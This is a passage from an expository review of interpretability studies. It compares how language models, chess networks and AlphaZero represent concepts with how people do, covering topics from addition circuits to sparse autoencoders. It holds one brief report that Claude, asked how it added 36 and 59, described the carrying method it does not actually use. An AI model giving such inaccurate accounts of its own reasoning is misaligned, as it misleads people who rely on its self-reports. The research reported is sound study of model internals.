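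The score also wasn't clearly related to how well models perform. Across 13 models, its correlation with results on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, was −0.20, which could easily be chance (p = 0.51). Shani and colleagues take this as a sign that compression isn't what makes concepts useful. The result could equally mean that the score doesn't measure anything important about a model's concepts.

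Other researchers who use a related method regard human categories as efficient. The information bottleneck, which Shani and colleagues adapted, normally rewards a grouping for preserving information about something outside it, such as the colour a speaker has in mind. Shani and colleagues had no such outside variable, so they used the tightness of the groups instead. Earlier research on colour names kept the outside variable and found that human naming systems compress well. *Evolution and Compression in LLMs* (Imel and Zaslavsky, 2026) reports that human-like categories can emerge in language models through the same principle of efficiency, although some leading models developed simpler ones.

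There is better evidence that models' categories are simpler for emotions. *Too Categorical to be Human* (2025) compared people's and models' answers to questions about emotional situations. It placed all the answers in one space of appraisals, which are judgements about a situation, such as how pleasant it is, so distances were measured the same way for both. In every model, different emotions were further apart than in people, and cases of the same emotion were closer together. Telling two emotions apart took the equivalent of about 3 to 4 dimensions in the models' answers, compared with 9 in people's. Models' categories of "anger" and "fear" therefore seem more sharply separated and less varied than people's, at least in what models write.

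### Closer agreement from other measurements

In *Analyze the Neurons, not the Embeddings*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2025) found much closer agreement with people by looking at which neurons respond to a concept. For each word, they collected 400 sentences that contained it and 1,000 about other things, then looked for "expert neurons", whose activity alone helped to tell the two sets apart. They measured the similarity of two words by dividing the number of expert neurons the words shared by the number that belonged to at least one of them. If "cat" and "dog" each had 100 expert neurons and shared 50, their similarity would be 50/150, or one third.

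The researchers tested three Pythia models with 70 million, 1 billion and 12 billion parameters. On 1,000 pairs of words, the correlations between this measure and people's similarity ratings were 0.70, 0.77 and 0.79. Agreement among people was 0.84. Comparing the words' activations in the last layer of the same models gave correlations of at most 0.25. Anyone who used only those activations would have concluded that the models represent similarity quite differently from people.

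The sentences may account for part of the high score. Another language model wrote them, and Fedzechkina and colleagues note that a sentence about cats may also mention dogs. A neuron that responds only to dogs could then be counted as an expert neuron for "cat". Still, the neurons reflected the relationship between general and specific categories. Of the expert neurons that "dog", "cat", "horse" and "cheetah" all shared, 42% were also experts for "animal", compared with less than 10% in the controls.

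Single words are awkward for studying concepts because a word like "bat" stands for more than one. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, used definitions instead. Their prompts gave descriptions, each followed by the right word, and then a new description, such as "Earth's natural satellite", for the model to complete. They took the activation from which the model predicted the word as its representation of the concept. With 24 examples in the prompt, Llama 3 70B produced the exact expected word 89% of the time.

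The researchers paired a description with a meaningless label in the prompt, then asked the model about the same description. When that pair was the only example, the model repeated the label. As they added correct examples of other concepts, it increasingly gave the proper word instead, so it wasn't simply copying answers from the prompt.

Similarities between these activations correlated at 0.78 with people's ratings on a standard set of word pairs, compared with 0.46 for FastText, another system that gives each word one fixed list of numbers. Assigning each object to the category whose average member was closest matched the human label 91% of the time. The researchers also used the activations to predict people's ratings of category members on particular features, such as the speed of animals, with a median correlation of 0.82 across 52 combinations of category and feature. Ratings of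 speed or size reflect graded differences within a category, which Shani and colleagues found missing from most models, although these ratings don't measure typicality.

Agreement was weaker when people had to choose the odd one out of three pictured objects. The model's activations predicted the choice 52% of the time, a little over halfway between the 33% expected from guessing and the ceiling of about 68% set by people's disagreement with each other. Du and colleagues (2025) collected odd-one-out choices from the models themselves in *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*. They derived 66 dimensions from 4.7 million choices about 1,854 objects, could interpret most of the dimensions, and found groupings similar to those in human data.

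A model's internal representations can also differ from what its output probabilities suggest. In *Is This Just Fantasy?*, Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this with sentences about events that are probable, improbable, impossible or inconceivable, such as chilling a drink with ice, snow, fire or yesterday, respectively. Earlier researchers, who looked at the probability a model gave each sentence, had doubted that models could reliably tell such categories apart. Lepori and colleagues instead took pairs of sentences from two categories, subtracted one sentence's activation at the full stop from the other's, and averaged the differences to get a direction in activation space along which they could place new sentences. In models with at least 2 billion parameters, these directions separated the categories as well as sentence probability did, and sometimes far better.

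The researchers then used each sentence's position along three of these directions to predict how many people would call the event possible. The table gives some results for Gemma 2 9B.

| Someone is about to… | People who said "possible" | Predicted from activations | Predicted from sentence probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| clean a car | 100% | 99% | 70% |
| clean a cloud | 5% | 9% | 57% |
| stay awake for 5 hours | 100% | 94% | 59% |
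| stay awake for 5 days | 53% | 67% | 63% |
| stay awake for 5 years | 5% | 25% | 60% |

The activations reflect even the borderline case of staying awake for five days, which divided people almost equally. The predictions from activations used three numbers, while those from sentence probability used only one. But the results were also worse when the researchers replaced the original three directions with three random ones, or with the three main axes of variation in the activations. The researchers also have some preliminary evidence from steering that the model uses the original directions when it writes.

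### Senses, movement and abstract ideas

In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) tested how much models miss by learning about the senses mainly from descriptions. They asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM and Gemini to rate about 4,442 words on scales that psychologists had used with people. Seven scales covered properties such as emotion and how easily a word brings an image to mind, six covered the senses, and five covered body movements. The questions about "flower" included how arousing it is, how much people experience it by smelling, and how much through actions of the torso.

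On most of the seven non-sensory scales, the models' ratings correlated above 0.5 with people's average ratings. The models agreed with people significantly less on the scales for the senses and movement. Since people also disagree with each other, the researchers checked whether a model resembled individual people less than those people resembled one another. They found no evidence of this in 16 of the 28 combinations of model and non-sensory scale, but in only 4 of 24 combinations for the senses and 2 of 20 for movement. All six involved GPT-4.

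Ratings on a single scale can miss how a concept's properties combine. Pasta and roses may both have strong smells, but people consider pasta more similar to noodles because they also take taste and appearance into account. The researchers therefore also compared models with people on the whole pattern of similarities between words. For the two OpenAI models, agreement with people was only slightly lower for the senses than for the non-sensory scales, but much lower for movement. For the two Google models, it was already much lower for the senses.

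Models trained on images as well as text agreed better with people on scales related to vision. This suggests that the missing experience partly explains the gap, although GPT-4 is newer and more capable than GPT-3.5, so images may not explain all of the improvement. The work with definitions also suggests this, as Xu, Zhang and colleagues found that Llama's activations predicted people's odd-one-out choices worst when people relied on colour or texture. The activations also helped predict brain activity in people looking at pictures of the objects, especially in areas that respond to particular categories, such as faces or places. But a representation built from human similarity judgements explained more of the activity in the areas that process an image first.

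These gaps may reflect incomplete knowledge of people rather than an alien way of grouping things, as when a model underestimates how much people use their hands to experience something. Xu, Zhang and colleagues compare the gap to the one between sighted people and people blind from birth, who learn about colour mostly by inference and know markedly different things about it.

The results also fit only part of Yudkowsky's prediction. The models did worst on movement, as he would expect for concepts about what one can do with things. He expected concepts that depend on how the thinker itself works to differ most, but the models did best on the group of scales that includes emotion. A model can learn to rate how people feel about a word without having feelings like theirs, so this result is weak evidence about the concepts it uses for its own purposes.

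Agreement on non-sensory scales doesn't extend to everything abstract. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) compared the kinds of properties that people and models associate with abstract concepts. It found a gap that remained across different prompts, in models trained to follow instructions, and in models that also handle images. A language model had sorted the properties into types. When two of the researchers sorted them by hand for three leading models, the average correlation with people rose by only 0.014. In a separate rating task, even the best model fell short of the human ceiling. Xu, Peng and colleagues may have found closer agreement because they asked the models for a number on a given scale. A model may accurately rate how positive people consider "justice" and still not list the properties that people would think of first.

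### How models represent years

Some studies test whether a model follows a known law of human perception instead of comparing its judgements with people's item by item. Li, Yang and colleagues did this for time in *The Other Mind* (AAAI 2026). They asked 12 models to rate the similarity of every pair of years from 1525 to 2524, a million ratings per model.

Human perception often follows the Weber–Fechner law, under which the same difference seems smaller when the quantities are larger. For example, it is easy to tell one candle from two, but not 100 from 101. Li and colleagues applied the law to years' distances from a reference year. They calculated how far apart two years on the same side of the reference year were by taking the difference between the logarithms of their distances from it. With 2025 as the reference year and base-2 logarithms, 2015 and 2005 are 1 unit apart, because they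 are 10 and 20 years away from 2025. The years 1825 and 1815 are only 0.07 units apart, because they are 200 and 210 years away. This formula predicted most models' ratings better than treating the years as ordinary numbers or counting how many digits differed.

The pattern was clearer in larger models. In the open models, Li and colleagues also found neurons that responded more strongly to a number labelled as a year than to the same number labelled as a number. Between 0.7% and 1.7% of the neurons they examined did this, and in the largest models these neurons were least active around the reference year.

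The evidence that this pattern is human-like is indirect, because Li and colleagues collected no ratings from people. They also chose 2025 as the reference year themselves. When they estimated it from the models' ratings, the results for the five models with a fairly clear reference year ranged from 2010 to 2024. The pattern may come partly from the training text. Li and colleagues also found that three text-embedding models bunched together years in the distant past and future. Writers say more about recent years, so a model has more information to distinguish them. People may bunch distant years together for the same reason.

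Li and colleagues warn that models could also develop frameworks that people would never anticipate. Their experiment doesn't provide an example, but it suggests how a model could come to resemble people by learning from what they write, without sharing their experience of time.

### Why the results differ

*Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (Suresh et al., 2023) reported that people's concepts had much the same structure whichever task researchers used to measure it, while the structure measured in models changed with the task. The models tested are long out of date, so the finding is mainly of historical interest. But newer studies still use very different tasks, which explains many of their disagreements.

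Asking a model for ratings tests what it can report about people. The classic typicality ratings were published in psychology papers decades ago, so a model could reproduce them from memory without using typicality for anything else. Memory can't fully explain the agreement, though, because the sensory and movement ratings were also public and the models did poorly on those. Measuring distances between activations avoids relying on the model's reports, but the results depend on which part of the model researchers examine and how they define distance.

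The result of a comparison with human judgements can depend on the layer studied. In Shani and colleagues' data, the layers that best separate categories capture typicality less well than the embeddings do. The best layer can also change during training, as it did in OLMo-7B, from layer 29 to layer 23. In Li and colleagues' study, early layers mostly represented years as plain numbers, and the distance from a reference year emerged only in later layers. Two researchers could therefore study the same model at different layers and disagree about whether it had a human-like concept of a year.

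Prompts matter for a similar reason. When Xu, Zhang and colleagues gave Llama 3 70B one example before the definition, the pattern of similarities among its concepts correlated at 0.80 with the pattern formed after 120 examples. With 24 examples, the correlation rose to 0.97 and the activations predicted human similarity judgements better. Shani and colleagues' results changed little across eight different sentences, but each sentence gave only the item's name, with no definition or examples to indicate its meaning.

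The age and size of the models matter too, though less consistently. Researchers need access to a model's internals to measure activations, so Shani and colleagues couldn't include closed models such as GPT-5 and Claude, and the models that Xu, Peng and colleagues questioned are several generations old. Larger open models were no better than smaller ones at reproducing human categories in English, but they were better in the other four languages, perhaps because the smaller models had learned too little from the limited text available. The 12-billion-parameter Pythia model was hardly closer to people than the 1-billion-parameter one. By contrast, the directions for possible and impossible events generalised well only in models with at least 2 billion parameters.

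Shani and colleagues tested models of up to 72 billion parameters and found no sign in English that larger models match human typicality judgements better, as they would if models were converging on human concepts. But their measure may not detect typicality even where it exists. Lepori and colleagues' method would allow a better test. Researchers could find the direction in a model's internal representations that separates typical from atypical members of some categories, such as birds and furniture, and check whether it also orders fruits and vehicles by typicality as people do.

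## Controlled studies in arithmetic, counting and chess

Differences between models and people are easier to trace in arithmetic than in judgments of how typical a robin is as a bird, because people have no agreed procedure for judging typicality. Schools teach a standard method for adding 36 and 59, so researchers can check whether a model goes through the same steps. They can also predict which wrong answer the model should give if they tamper with one of those steps. Counting has the same advantage. Chess has it to a lesser degree, since nobody knows the best move in most positions, but players have named many of the ideas they use to choose one.

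### Two paths to 95

To add 36 and 59 on paper, most people start with the last digits. They add 6 and 9 to get 15, write 5 and carry 1. Then they add the tens, 3 + 5 + 1 = 9, and get 95.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024, does this sum. The researchers trained a replacement for the model's multi-layer perceptrons, made of 30 million features, only a few of which are active at once. They used it to graph which features strengthened or weakened others on the way to an answer. Because these graphs describe the replacement rather than Claude itself, they tested them by suppressing and swapping features in the original model.

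The graph for 36 + 59 has two parallel paths. The first estimates the size of the sum. A feature for adding something near 57 feeds one for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, which feeds a feature for sums near 92. The values don't match exactly because each feature covers a range of numbers. The second path computes the last digit by combining "ends in 6" with "ends in 9" to get "the sum ends in 5".

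Neither path is enough alone. The first gives 92, which is off by 3, and the second gives only the last digit, 5, which would also fit 15, 25 or 85. Together they identify 95, because it is the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92. The next closest, 85, is 7 away. The model doesn't need to carry the 1, because the rough estimate is based on the whole numbers and already includes it.

When the researchers asked Claude how it had got 95, it described the standard school method, including carrying the 1. They also traced how the model produced 95 in this longer prompt and found the same features as before. Lindsey and colleagues think the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, but learned to add by a different process. Its explanation is therefore poor evidence of how it adds.

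The feature for 6 + 9 was also active in texts that aren't about arithmetic, including tables of astronomical measurements, a list of a company's costs, and academic references such as one to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal began around 1960, so the year of a volume is 1959 plus its number, and finding the year of volume 36 means adding numbers that end in 9 and 6. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for 9 + 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998, as it should if the model was adding. Someone who saw only the texts might miss this sum and call the feature polysemantic.

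The addition circuit uses a familiar concept, an entry from the addition table that children memorise, within a procedure that schools don't teach. The procedure is much like what people do when they check a bill by estimating the total and looking at the last digit. It is harder to say how typical this is of the model's other computations. Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their examples from those successes. If unfamiliar concepts make a graph harder to read, the published cases will make the model look more familiar than it is.

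### Several mechanisms for one fact

Claude can also reach one answer in more than one way at once. Given the words "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", it activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin". When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the Texas features with California features, the model answered "Sacramento", so it was using the state as an intermediate step. But the attribution graph for the original prompt contained a shortcut to "Austin" alongside this two-step route.

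The Decoder's *AI models don't have a unified "self"* reports that, in Anthropic's experiments, Claude uses one mechanism to represent the fact that bananas are yellow and a separate, unconnected one to confirm that the statement "Bananas are yellow" is true. We would expect a person to use a single belief for both. Josh Batson of Anthropic compares the model to a book that recommends pizza on one page and pasta on another, where it makes no sense to ask what the book really thinks.

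This complicates any claim that a model has a single concept of something. Researchers may correctly identify a human-like concept of truth or colour in one task, while the model relies on something else in another. This may also partly explain why comparisons with human judgements give different results when researchers change the question.

### Numbers on a helix

The features in Claude show which properties of numbers the model uses, such as rough size and last digit. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) studied how three other models arrange the numbers themselves. They tested the models on all 10,000 sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia-6.9B got 77.2% and Llama 3.1 8B got 98.0%.

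One direction in the activations grows steadily with the number, as a linear probe for size would find. Other parts repeat. The activations for 6, 16 and 26 resemble each other in one respect, and those of all even numbers in another. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted both patterns with a single formula:

activation for a ≈ a × d + Σ [cos(2πa/T) × c_T + sin(2πa/T) × s_T], with T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

Here d, c_T and s_T are directions. Each value of T gives a circle that the numbers go around once every T steps. For T = 10, the circle and the line together make a helix on which 6, 16 and 26 are directly above one another. The full formula has four circles and one line, so it describes each number with nine components.

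On a circle, adding numbers means adding turns. A whole turn ends where it started, so on a clock, ten hours after five o'clock is three o'clock. The table shows this addition for 36 and 59.

| Period of the circle | 36 | 59 | Total, without whole turns | What this says about the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | It is odd |
| 5 | 1/5 | 4/5 | 0 | It is a multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 6/10 | 9/10 | 5/10 | It ends in 5 |
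| 100 | 36/100 | 59/100 | 95/100 | Its last two digits are 95 |

The other circles are still useful alongside the one in the last row, because neighbouring numbers on that circle are only 3.6 degrees apart and a little noise could turn 95 into 94 or 96. On the circle of ten, neighbours are 36 degrees apart. The large circle therefore suits rough size and the small ones suit exact digits, much as in Claude.

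To check that the models use these circles, the researchers ran a model on a sum with the wrong first number, replaced that number's activation with the one the formula gives for the right number, and measured how much the right answer's score rose. In the tests they tabulate, inserting the right number's real activation raised the score by 8.34, and inserting the nine-component helix version raised it by 7.21. A version built from the nine main axes of variation in the activations raised it by 6.13, and a polynomial of similar size raised it by 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in random order had no such effect.

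In GPT-J, attention modules in layers 9 to 14 carry most of the information about the two numbers to the final token. The multi-layer perceptrons in layers 14 to 18 then build a helix for the sum, and later layers turn it into an answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the model combines the two numbers' helices using the trigonometric identities for adding angles, but they couldn't isolate this step. Other researchers see addition in language models as a collection of rules of thumb in separate neurons, and Kantamneni and Tegmark allow that the helix method may be one of several that a model uses together. The helix explains less about other tasks. For multiplying by 1.5, it raised the score by 5.16, compared with 7.86 for the real activation, so the models probably represent something about numbers that the helix leaves out.

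Circles are an unfamiliar way to represent numbers, but Kantamneni and Tegmark point out that decimal notation has the same structure, since the ones digit repeats every ten numbers and the tens digit every hundred. They suggest that models use circles because this gives more accurate answers, which is also why people write digits instead of adding lengths on a slide rule.

### Knowing when a line is full

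Court rulings, old emails and computer code often have a maximum line width, and a model trained on them has to learn when to start a new line. A person can see how much room is left, but the model receives tokens, which don't show how many characters they contain, so it must keep count of the characters in the line.

In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026; first appeared October 2025) investigated how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in text wrapped to a fixed width. In one example, lines can have up to 50 characters, and the last line has reached 42 with "also called". The word "tin" would fit, bringing the line to 46 characters, but "aluminum" would bring it to 51, so the model should break the line first. The text doesn't state the limit, so the model has to infer it from the earlier lines. On prose that the researchers had wrapped at widths from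 15 to 150 characters, it predicted line breaks correctly by the third line.

Gurnee and colleagues found ten features that track the position in the line. One is active between about 35 and 55 characters, the next between about 45 and 65, and the others overlap in the same way, so that two are active at most positions. The ranges get wider further along the line, so the count becomes less precise as it grows, just as models' similarity ratings distinguish less between distant years. The researchers compare the features to place cells, neurons in animals' brains that respond to particular locations.

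One continuous curve underlies the ten features. When the researchers averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150, the averages lay along a twisting curve, and six dimensions captured 95% of their variance. On a straight line, 150 positions would have to be very close together or stretch over an enormous range, and giving each count its own dimension would take 150 dimensions. A curve that bends through six dimensions keeps neighbouring counts distinguishable without needing such a large range or so many dimensions.

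The curve also helps the model compare the length of the current line with the width of earlier lines, which it stores on a second curve. Certain attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention module, rotate one curve against the other so that the two match best when the current line is slightly shorter than the limit. A single head can't distinguish 5 remaining characters from 17, but several heads with different offsets cover the whole range. Near the end of the network, the model represents the remaining space and the length of the next word in perpendicular directions, so a single flat boundary separates cases where the word fits from cases where it doesn't.

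Interventions support this account. Removing the six dimensions from an early layer made the model's predictions much worse where a line should end but had little effect elsewhere. Putting in the average activation for a different count changed whether the model broke the line after "also called".

Probes could have misled the researchers in two ways. The model doesn't store the character count along a single direction, but a linear probe predicted the count very well (R² of 0.985), which might suggest that it does. Gurnee and colleagues had also tried probing before they looked at the features, and made little progress. In hindsight, they were looking for quantities other than those the model represents cleanly. Had they stopped there, they might have concluded that the model had no human-like notion of line length.

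Here too, the difference between the model's concepts and human ones is in their form. The model represents several quantities that any typesetter would recognise: characters used, line width, characters left and the length of the next word. No one has a word for "between 35 and 55 characters into the line", but the category is easy to understand, and it looks like a separate concept only if we examine one feature without its neighbours.

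Both number studies were likely to end this way because the researchers picked tasks in which they already knew the relevant quantities. It would be difficult to find a concept with no human counterpart by looking for a known quantity such as a character count. Gurnee and colleagues also say that their geometric approach is hard to apply to concepts that nobody knows how to put on a scale.

### Do human chess concepts fade?

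Chess offers more room for unfamiliar concepts, because the best programs play better than any human. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) studies a transformer with 270 million parameters that plays at grandmaster level without searching ahead. The model reads a chess position as a string of characters, followed by a possible move, and isn't a language model in the usual sense.

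Lomasov and colleagues trained probes for six concepts from human strategy, such as control of the centre and knight outposts (knights on protected squares deep in the opponent's territory). The examples came from 1,500 positions that experts had chosen to illustrate such concepts. In the early layers, the best probes recognised the concepts with up to 85% accuracy. By layer 15 of 18, accuracy had typically dropped to between 50 and 65%, when guessing would give about 50%. They conclude that the network drifts towards "alien representations" as it gets closer to choosing a move.

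The drop shows that the probes found less, but not what, if anything, replaced the human concepts. The concepts may still have been there in another form or at another token. Two of the three types of probe are linear and read only the token for the move, so they could miss information in the same way as the first probes for black and white discs in Othello.

The third probe is a small network that reads all 79 tokens, but it does little to answer this objection. It could in principle match one of the linear probes by ignoring every token but the last and doing the same calculation, yet it scored 12 to 17 percentage points lower than that probe on standard chess. It evidently missed information that was available, so its poor results in deep layers are weak evidence.

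The deep layers may also no longer need the human concepts. A layer just before the network rates a move may need to represent how good the move is, but not that it creates an outpost. The deep layers would then contain fewer human concepts without containing any alien ones. To distinguish these possibilities, researchers would have to identify what the deep layers do represent and test how changing it affects the network's moves, which Lomasov and colleagues didn't do.

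Two other chess networks show little sign of the same fading. *Playing Dumb* (2026) probed a chess transformer for 172 concepts and found an average accuracy of 96% after each of the two blocks for which it gives results. Accuracy barely changed when the network had to imitate weaker players, which doesn't fit well with the idea that stronger play comes at the expense of human concepts. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) looked at the moves that each layer of another network would choose. Preferences for standard chess concepts fluctuated in the early layers and followed steadier trends in the later ones. Preferences aren't the same as probe accuracy, but this pattern would be surprising if human concepts mattered only in the early layers.

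Lomasov and colleagues also tested their probes on 240 expert-labelled positions from Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces on the back row so that memorised openings are useless. They report that accuracy dropped by 10 to 20%, but their table shows drops of about 1.5 to 12 percentage points, averaging about 8. They take the drop as a sign that the network relies on memorised patterns instead of abstract concepts.

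That may be partly right, since the network plays Chess960 much worse. But the probes had learned from standard positions, and a probe can pick up whatever accompanies a concept in its training examples, as the restaurant reviews showed. If knight outposts in ordinary games tend to occur alongside certain pawn formations, a probe could rely on the pawns to detect outposts and then do worse in Chess960, even if the network's concept of an outpost hadn't changed. Training new probes on Chess960 alone didn't help, though 240 positions are very few for training a probe.

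### What AlphaZero taught grandmasters

AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without human games or text. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* found that many human chess concepts can still be read accurately from its network. Since AlphaZero could not have copied these concepts from people, this is a kind of evidence for convergence that language models, which learn from human text, can't provide.

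Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that AlphaZero has and people lack. They began with chess positions in which two late versions of the program chose different moves, since the stronger version had presumably learned something about those positions that the weaker one hadn't.

AlphaZero's network judges positions, and a search procedure uses these judgements to explore possible continuations. For each position, the researchers compared the continuation that AlphaZero preferred with others that it had rejected. They then looked for a vector v that satisfies

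v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step t,

where z⁺ₜ is the network's activation after t moves of the preferred line and z⁻ₜ is the activation at the same point in a rejected one. In other words, v picks out something that the preferred line has more of from start to finish. (They reversed the inequality for plans that work by avoiding something.) Many vectors may meet this condition, so the method chooses the one with the smallest total of absolute values, which tends to involve few neurons. If one neuron is more active throughout the preferred line and the rest go up and down, v can ignore the rest.

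The method produces many vectors, including ones for well-known ideas and ones that apply to a single position. Schut and colleagues used two filters to remove these. The first tested whether a concept could be taught. They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of the concept's example positions. They trained it on some of the examples and tested it on others. The concept passed only if the earlier version learned more from these examples than from random positions in AlphaZero's games. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates.

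The second filter tested for novelty. The researchers ran games by AlphaZero and games by grandmasters through the network, and kept a concept only if they could reconstruct its vector better from the activations in AlphaZero's games than from those in the grandmasters' games. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, and fewer than 20 in every 1,000 candidates survived both filters. The test is indirect, since a concept could fit AlphaZero's games better even if grandmasters understand it. They might seldom get to play it, or avoid it because it is too hard to calculate.

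Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn the surviving concepts. Each grandmaster first attempted four puzzles per concept, for three or four concepts. They then saw AlphaZero's solutions to those puzzles, without explanations or labels, and attempted new puzzles for the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
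|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

(The published table lists the last score as 7 of 15, but four puzzles per concept make 16, which also fits the stated gain of 6%.) Scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, and Schut and colleagues give a standard error of 0.12, which looks too small. With whole-number scores, eight gains, three ties and two losses that average 0.85 can't have a standard error much below 0.3. The improvement may still be real, but the evidence for it is weaker than it would be if the standard error were 0.12.

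It is also unclear what the grandmasters learned. The new puzzles may have been easier, or, as the researchers acknowledge, seeing AlphaZero's solutions may have prompted the players to look for counterintuitive moves in general. Unlike the experiment with the earlier version of AlphaZero, the grandmaster study had no comparison group that trained on random positions. Only four grandmasters took part, and Schut and colleagues call the result a proof of concept.

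One example shows what such a concept is like. A grandmaster wanted to move a bishop to a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero first attacks with the bishop, which provokes Black into advancing a pawn, and only then retreats it to the grandmaster's square. The pawn's advance justifies the seemingly wasted move by weakening Black's king. Three moves later, White can give up its queen for a knight and a bishop and come out ahead. Without the pawn's advance, the same sacrifice would lose. In another puzzle for the same concept, AlphaZero prepares a pawn sacrifice right next to its own king, which players normally try to keep safe. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of its four puzzles before the lesson and two of four afterwards.

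Chess players already know every idea here, including sacrifices and provoking weaknesses, but the combination surprised them. Schut and colleagues admit that it isn't obvious to a human what the two puzzles have in common. They suspect that people learn early which ideas belong in which positions, while AlphaZero formed its own associations. They also warn that describing a new concept in words will make it sound like existing ones, because those are what the words already refer to.

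Of these studies, the AlphaZero one therefore gives the best evidence of concepts that experts didn't already have, rather than familiar ones in a new format. Yet at least some of these concepts appear to be learnable from a handful of examples. The selection process favoured this outcome, since the first filter discarded any concept that a weaker program couldn't learn from examples. Any AlphaZero concepts that can't be taught this way would have been among the 97.6% discarded. The results also don't show that language models have such concepts. AlphaZero developed its concepts by playing to win, without human examples, whereas a language model starts from human writing, even if its developers later train it by reward.

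## Surveys of neurons and extracted features

In the studies of addition and line breaks, researchers started from quantities they already understood. In a survey, they instead take a large number of the model's internal units, without deciding in advance what to look for, and try to describe what each one responds to. This should be a good way to find concepts that people lack, if researchers can tell an unfamiliar concept from a bad description.

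### How researchers label a unit

Neurons, the individual units of the multi-layer perceptrons, are the most obvious place to start a survey. For each token, a neuron computes a single number from the current activation, multiplies a fixed vector by that number, and adds the result to the running total that later layers use.

To label a neuron, researchers run a large collection of text through the model and pick out the passages on which the neuron is most active. Because there are so many neurons, another language model usually writes the label that fits these passages, such as "legal clauses". The researchers then test whether the label predicts the neuron's activity on new text. In a simulation test, a language model sees only the label and a new passage, and guesses how active the neuron is on each token. The score is the correlation between its guesses and the actual activity. Two other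 tests need less compute and ask for yes-or-no answers. In detection, the language model judges whether each passage activates the neuron. In fuzzing, it sees passages with some tokens marked and judges whether these are the tokens that activate the neuron.

Testing on new text matters because a reader can find something in common among almost any twenty passages. But Feldhus and Kopf point out that a high score on such a test may partly reflect how good the judging model is at spotting patterns.

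The first large surveys found few interpretable neurons. In 2023, OpenAI researchers used GPT-4 to label the 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, an older model. Only about 1,000 of the labels, or one in 300, scored at least 0.8 out of 1 when used to predict the neuron's activations. Nick Cammarata, who started the project and now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, recalls in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that about 1.7% of the neurons were interpretable by the project's most generous measure.

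Anthropic did no better with a much smaller model. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) examined in detail a transformer with one layer and 512 neurons. Its rubric for how understandable a neuron was went up to 14, and by Cammarata's account the median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. One neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, Korean text and HTTP requests, the messages that browsers send to websites.

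### Superposition

Most researchers attributed such neurons to superposition, the idea that a network represents more features than it has neurons by using a different combination of neurons for each feature. The table uses invented numbers to show how two neurons could represent three features.

| Feature in the text | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Academic citation | 1 | 0 |
| Korean text | −0.5 | 0.87 |
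| HTTP request | −0.5 | −0.87 |

A later layer can detect a feature by multiplying the two neurons' values by the numbers in that feature's row and adding the results. With the citation row, the total is 1 for a citation and −0.5 for either Korean text or an HTTP request, so a total above zero means there is a citation. The other two rows work the same way. If two features occur together, the total for each falls to 0.5. If all three occur together, the values cancel out and none of the features can be detected, but few passages contain all three.

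Anyone who looked only at neuron 1 would see it respond to all three. On this account, the network has three familiar concepts rather than one odd one, and they share a neuron only because they rarely interfere with each other. The network could have combined many other sets of features almost equally well, so we can learn almost nothing about how it understands these concepts from the fact that they share a neuron.

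Bricken and colleagues identified a second reason why neurons might mix unrelated things. Suppose a network has a single neuron that can only be on or off, and the text contains four equally common features, A, B, C and D, each followed by its own token. If the neuron is on only for A, the network predicts A's token perfectly and has to guess among three tokens the rest of the time. Its average prediction error is ¾ × ln 3 ≈ 0.82. If the neuron is on for both A and B, the network always has to guess between two tokens, and the error is ln 2 ≈ 0.69. It therefore does better with the polysemantic neuron, even though there is no superposition. They had tried to train models whose neurons would each have one meaning, and concluded that this approach wouldn't work. (Some developers have since built models around named concepts from the start.)

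### What sparse autoencoders find

If superposition is the problem, researchers need to recover the features from the neurons, and sparse autoencoders are the most common tool for this. Bricken and colleagues trained autoencoders with between 512 and 131,072 features on 8 billion samples of activity from the 512 neurons. They studied a set of 4,096 features most closely and argued that the typical one was interpretable. Several features also had specific effects on the model's output and didn't correspond to any single neuron. They left open whether a model is made of such features or whether the features are just a convenient description, and several problems have since made this harder to settle.

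Features split as the list gets longer. A short list might contain one feature for dogs, while a longer one has separate features for terriers, sheepdogs and dogs in cartoons. The lists with 512 and 131,072 features both describe the same 512 neurons. Anthropic's summary of the same research, *Decomposing Language Models Into Understandable Components*, calls the length of the list a "knob" for choosing between a coarse view of the model and a finer one. Because researchers choose the length, an autoencoder's features alone can't show whether a model's concepts are coarser or finer than ours.

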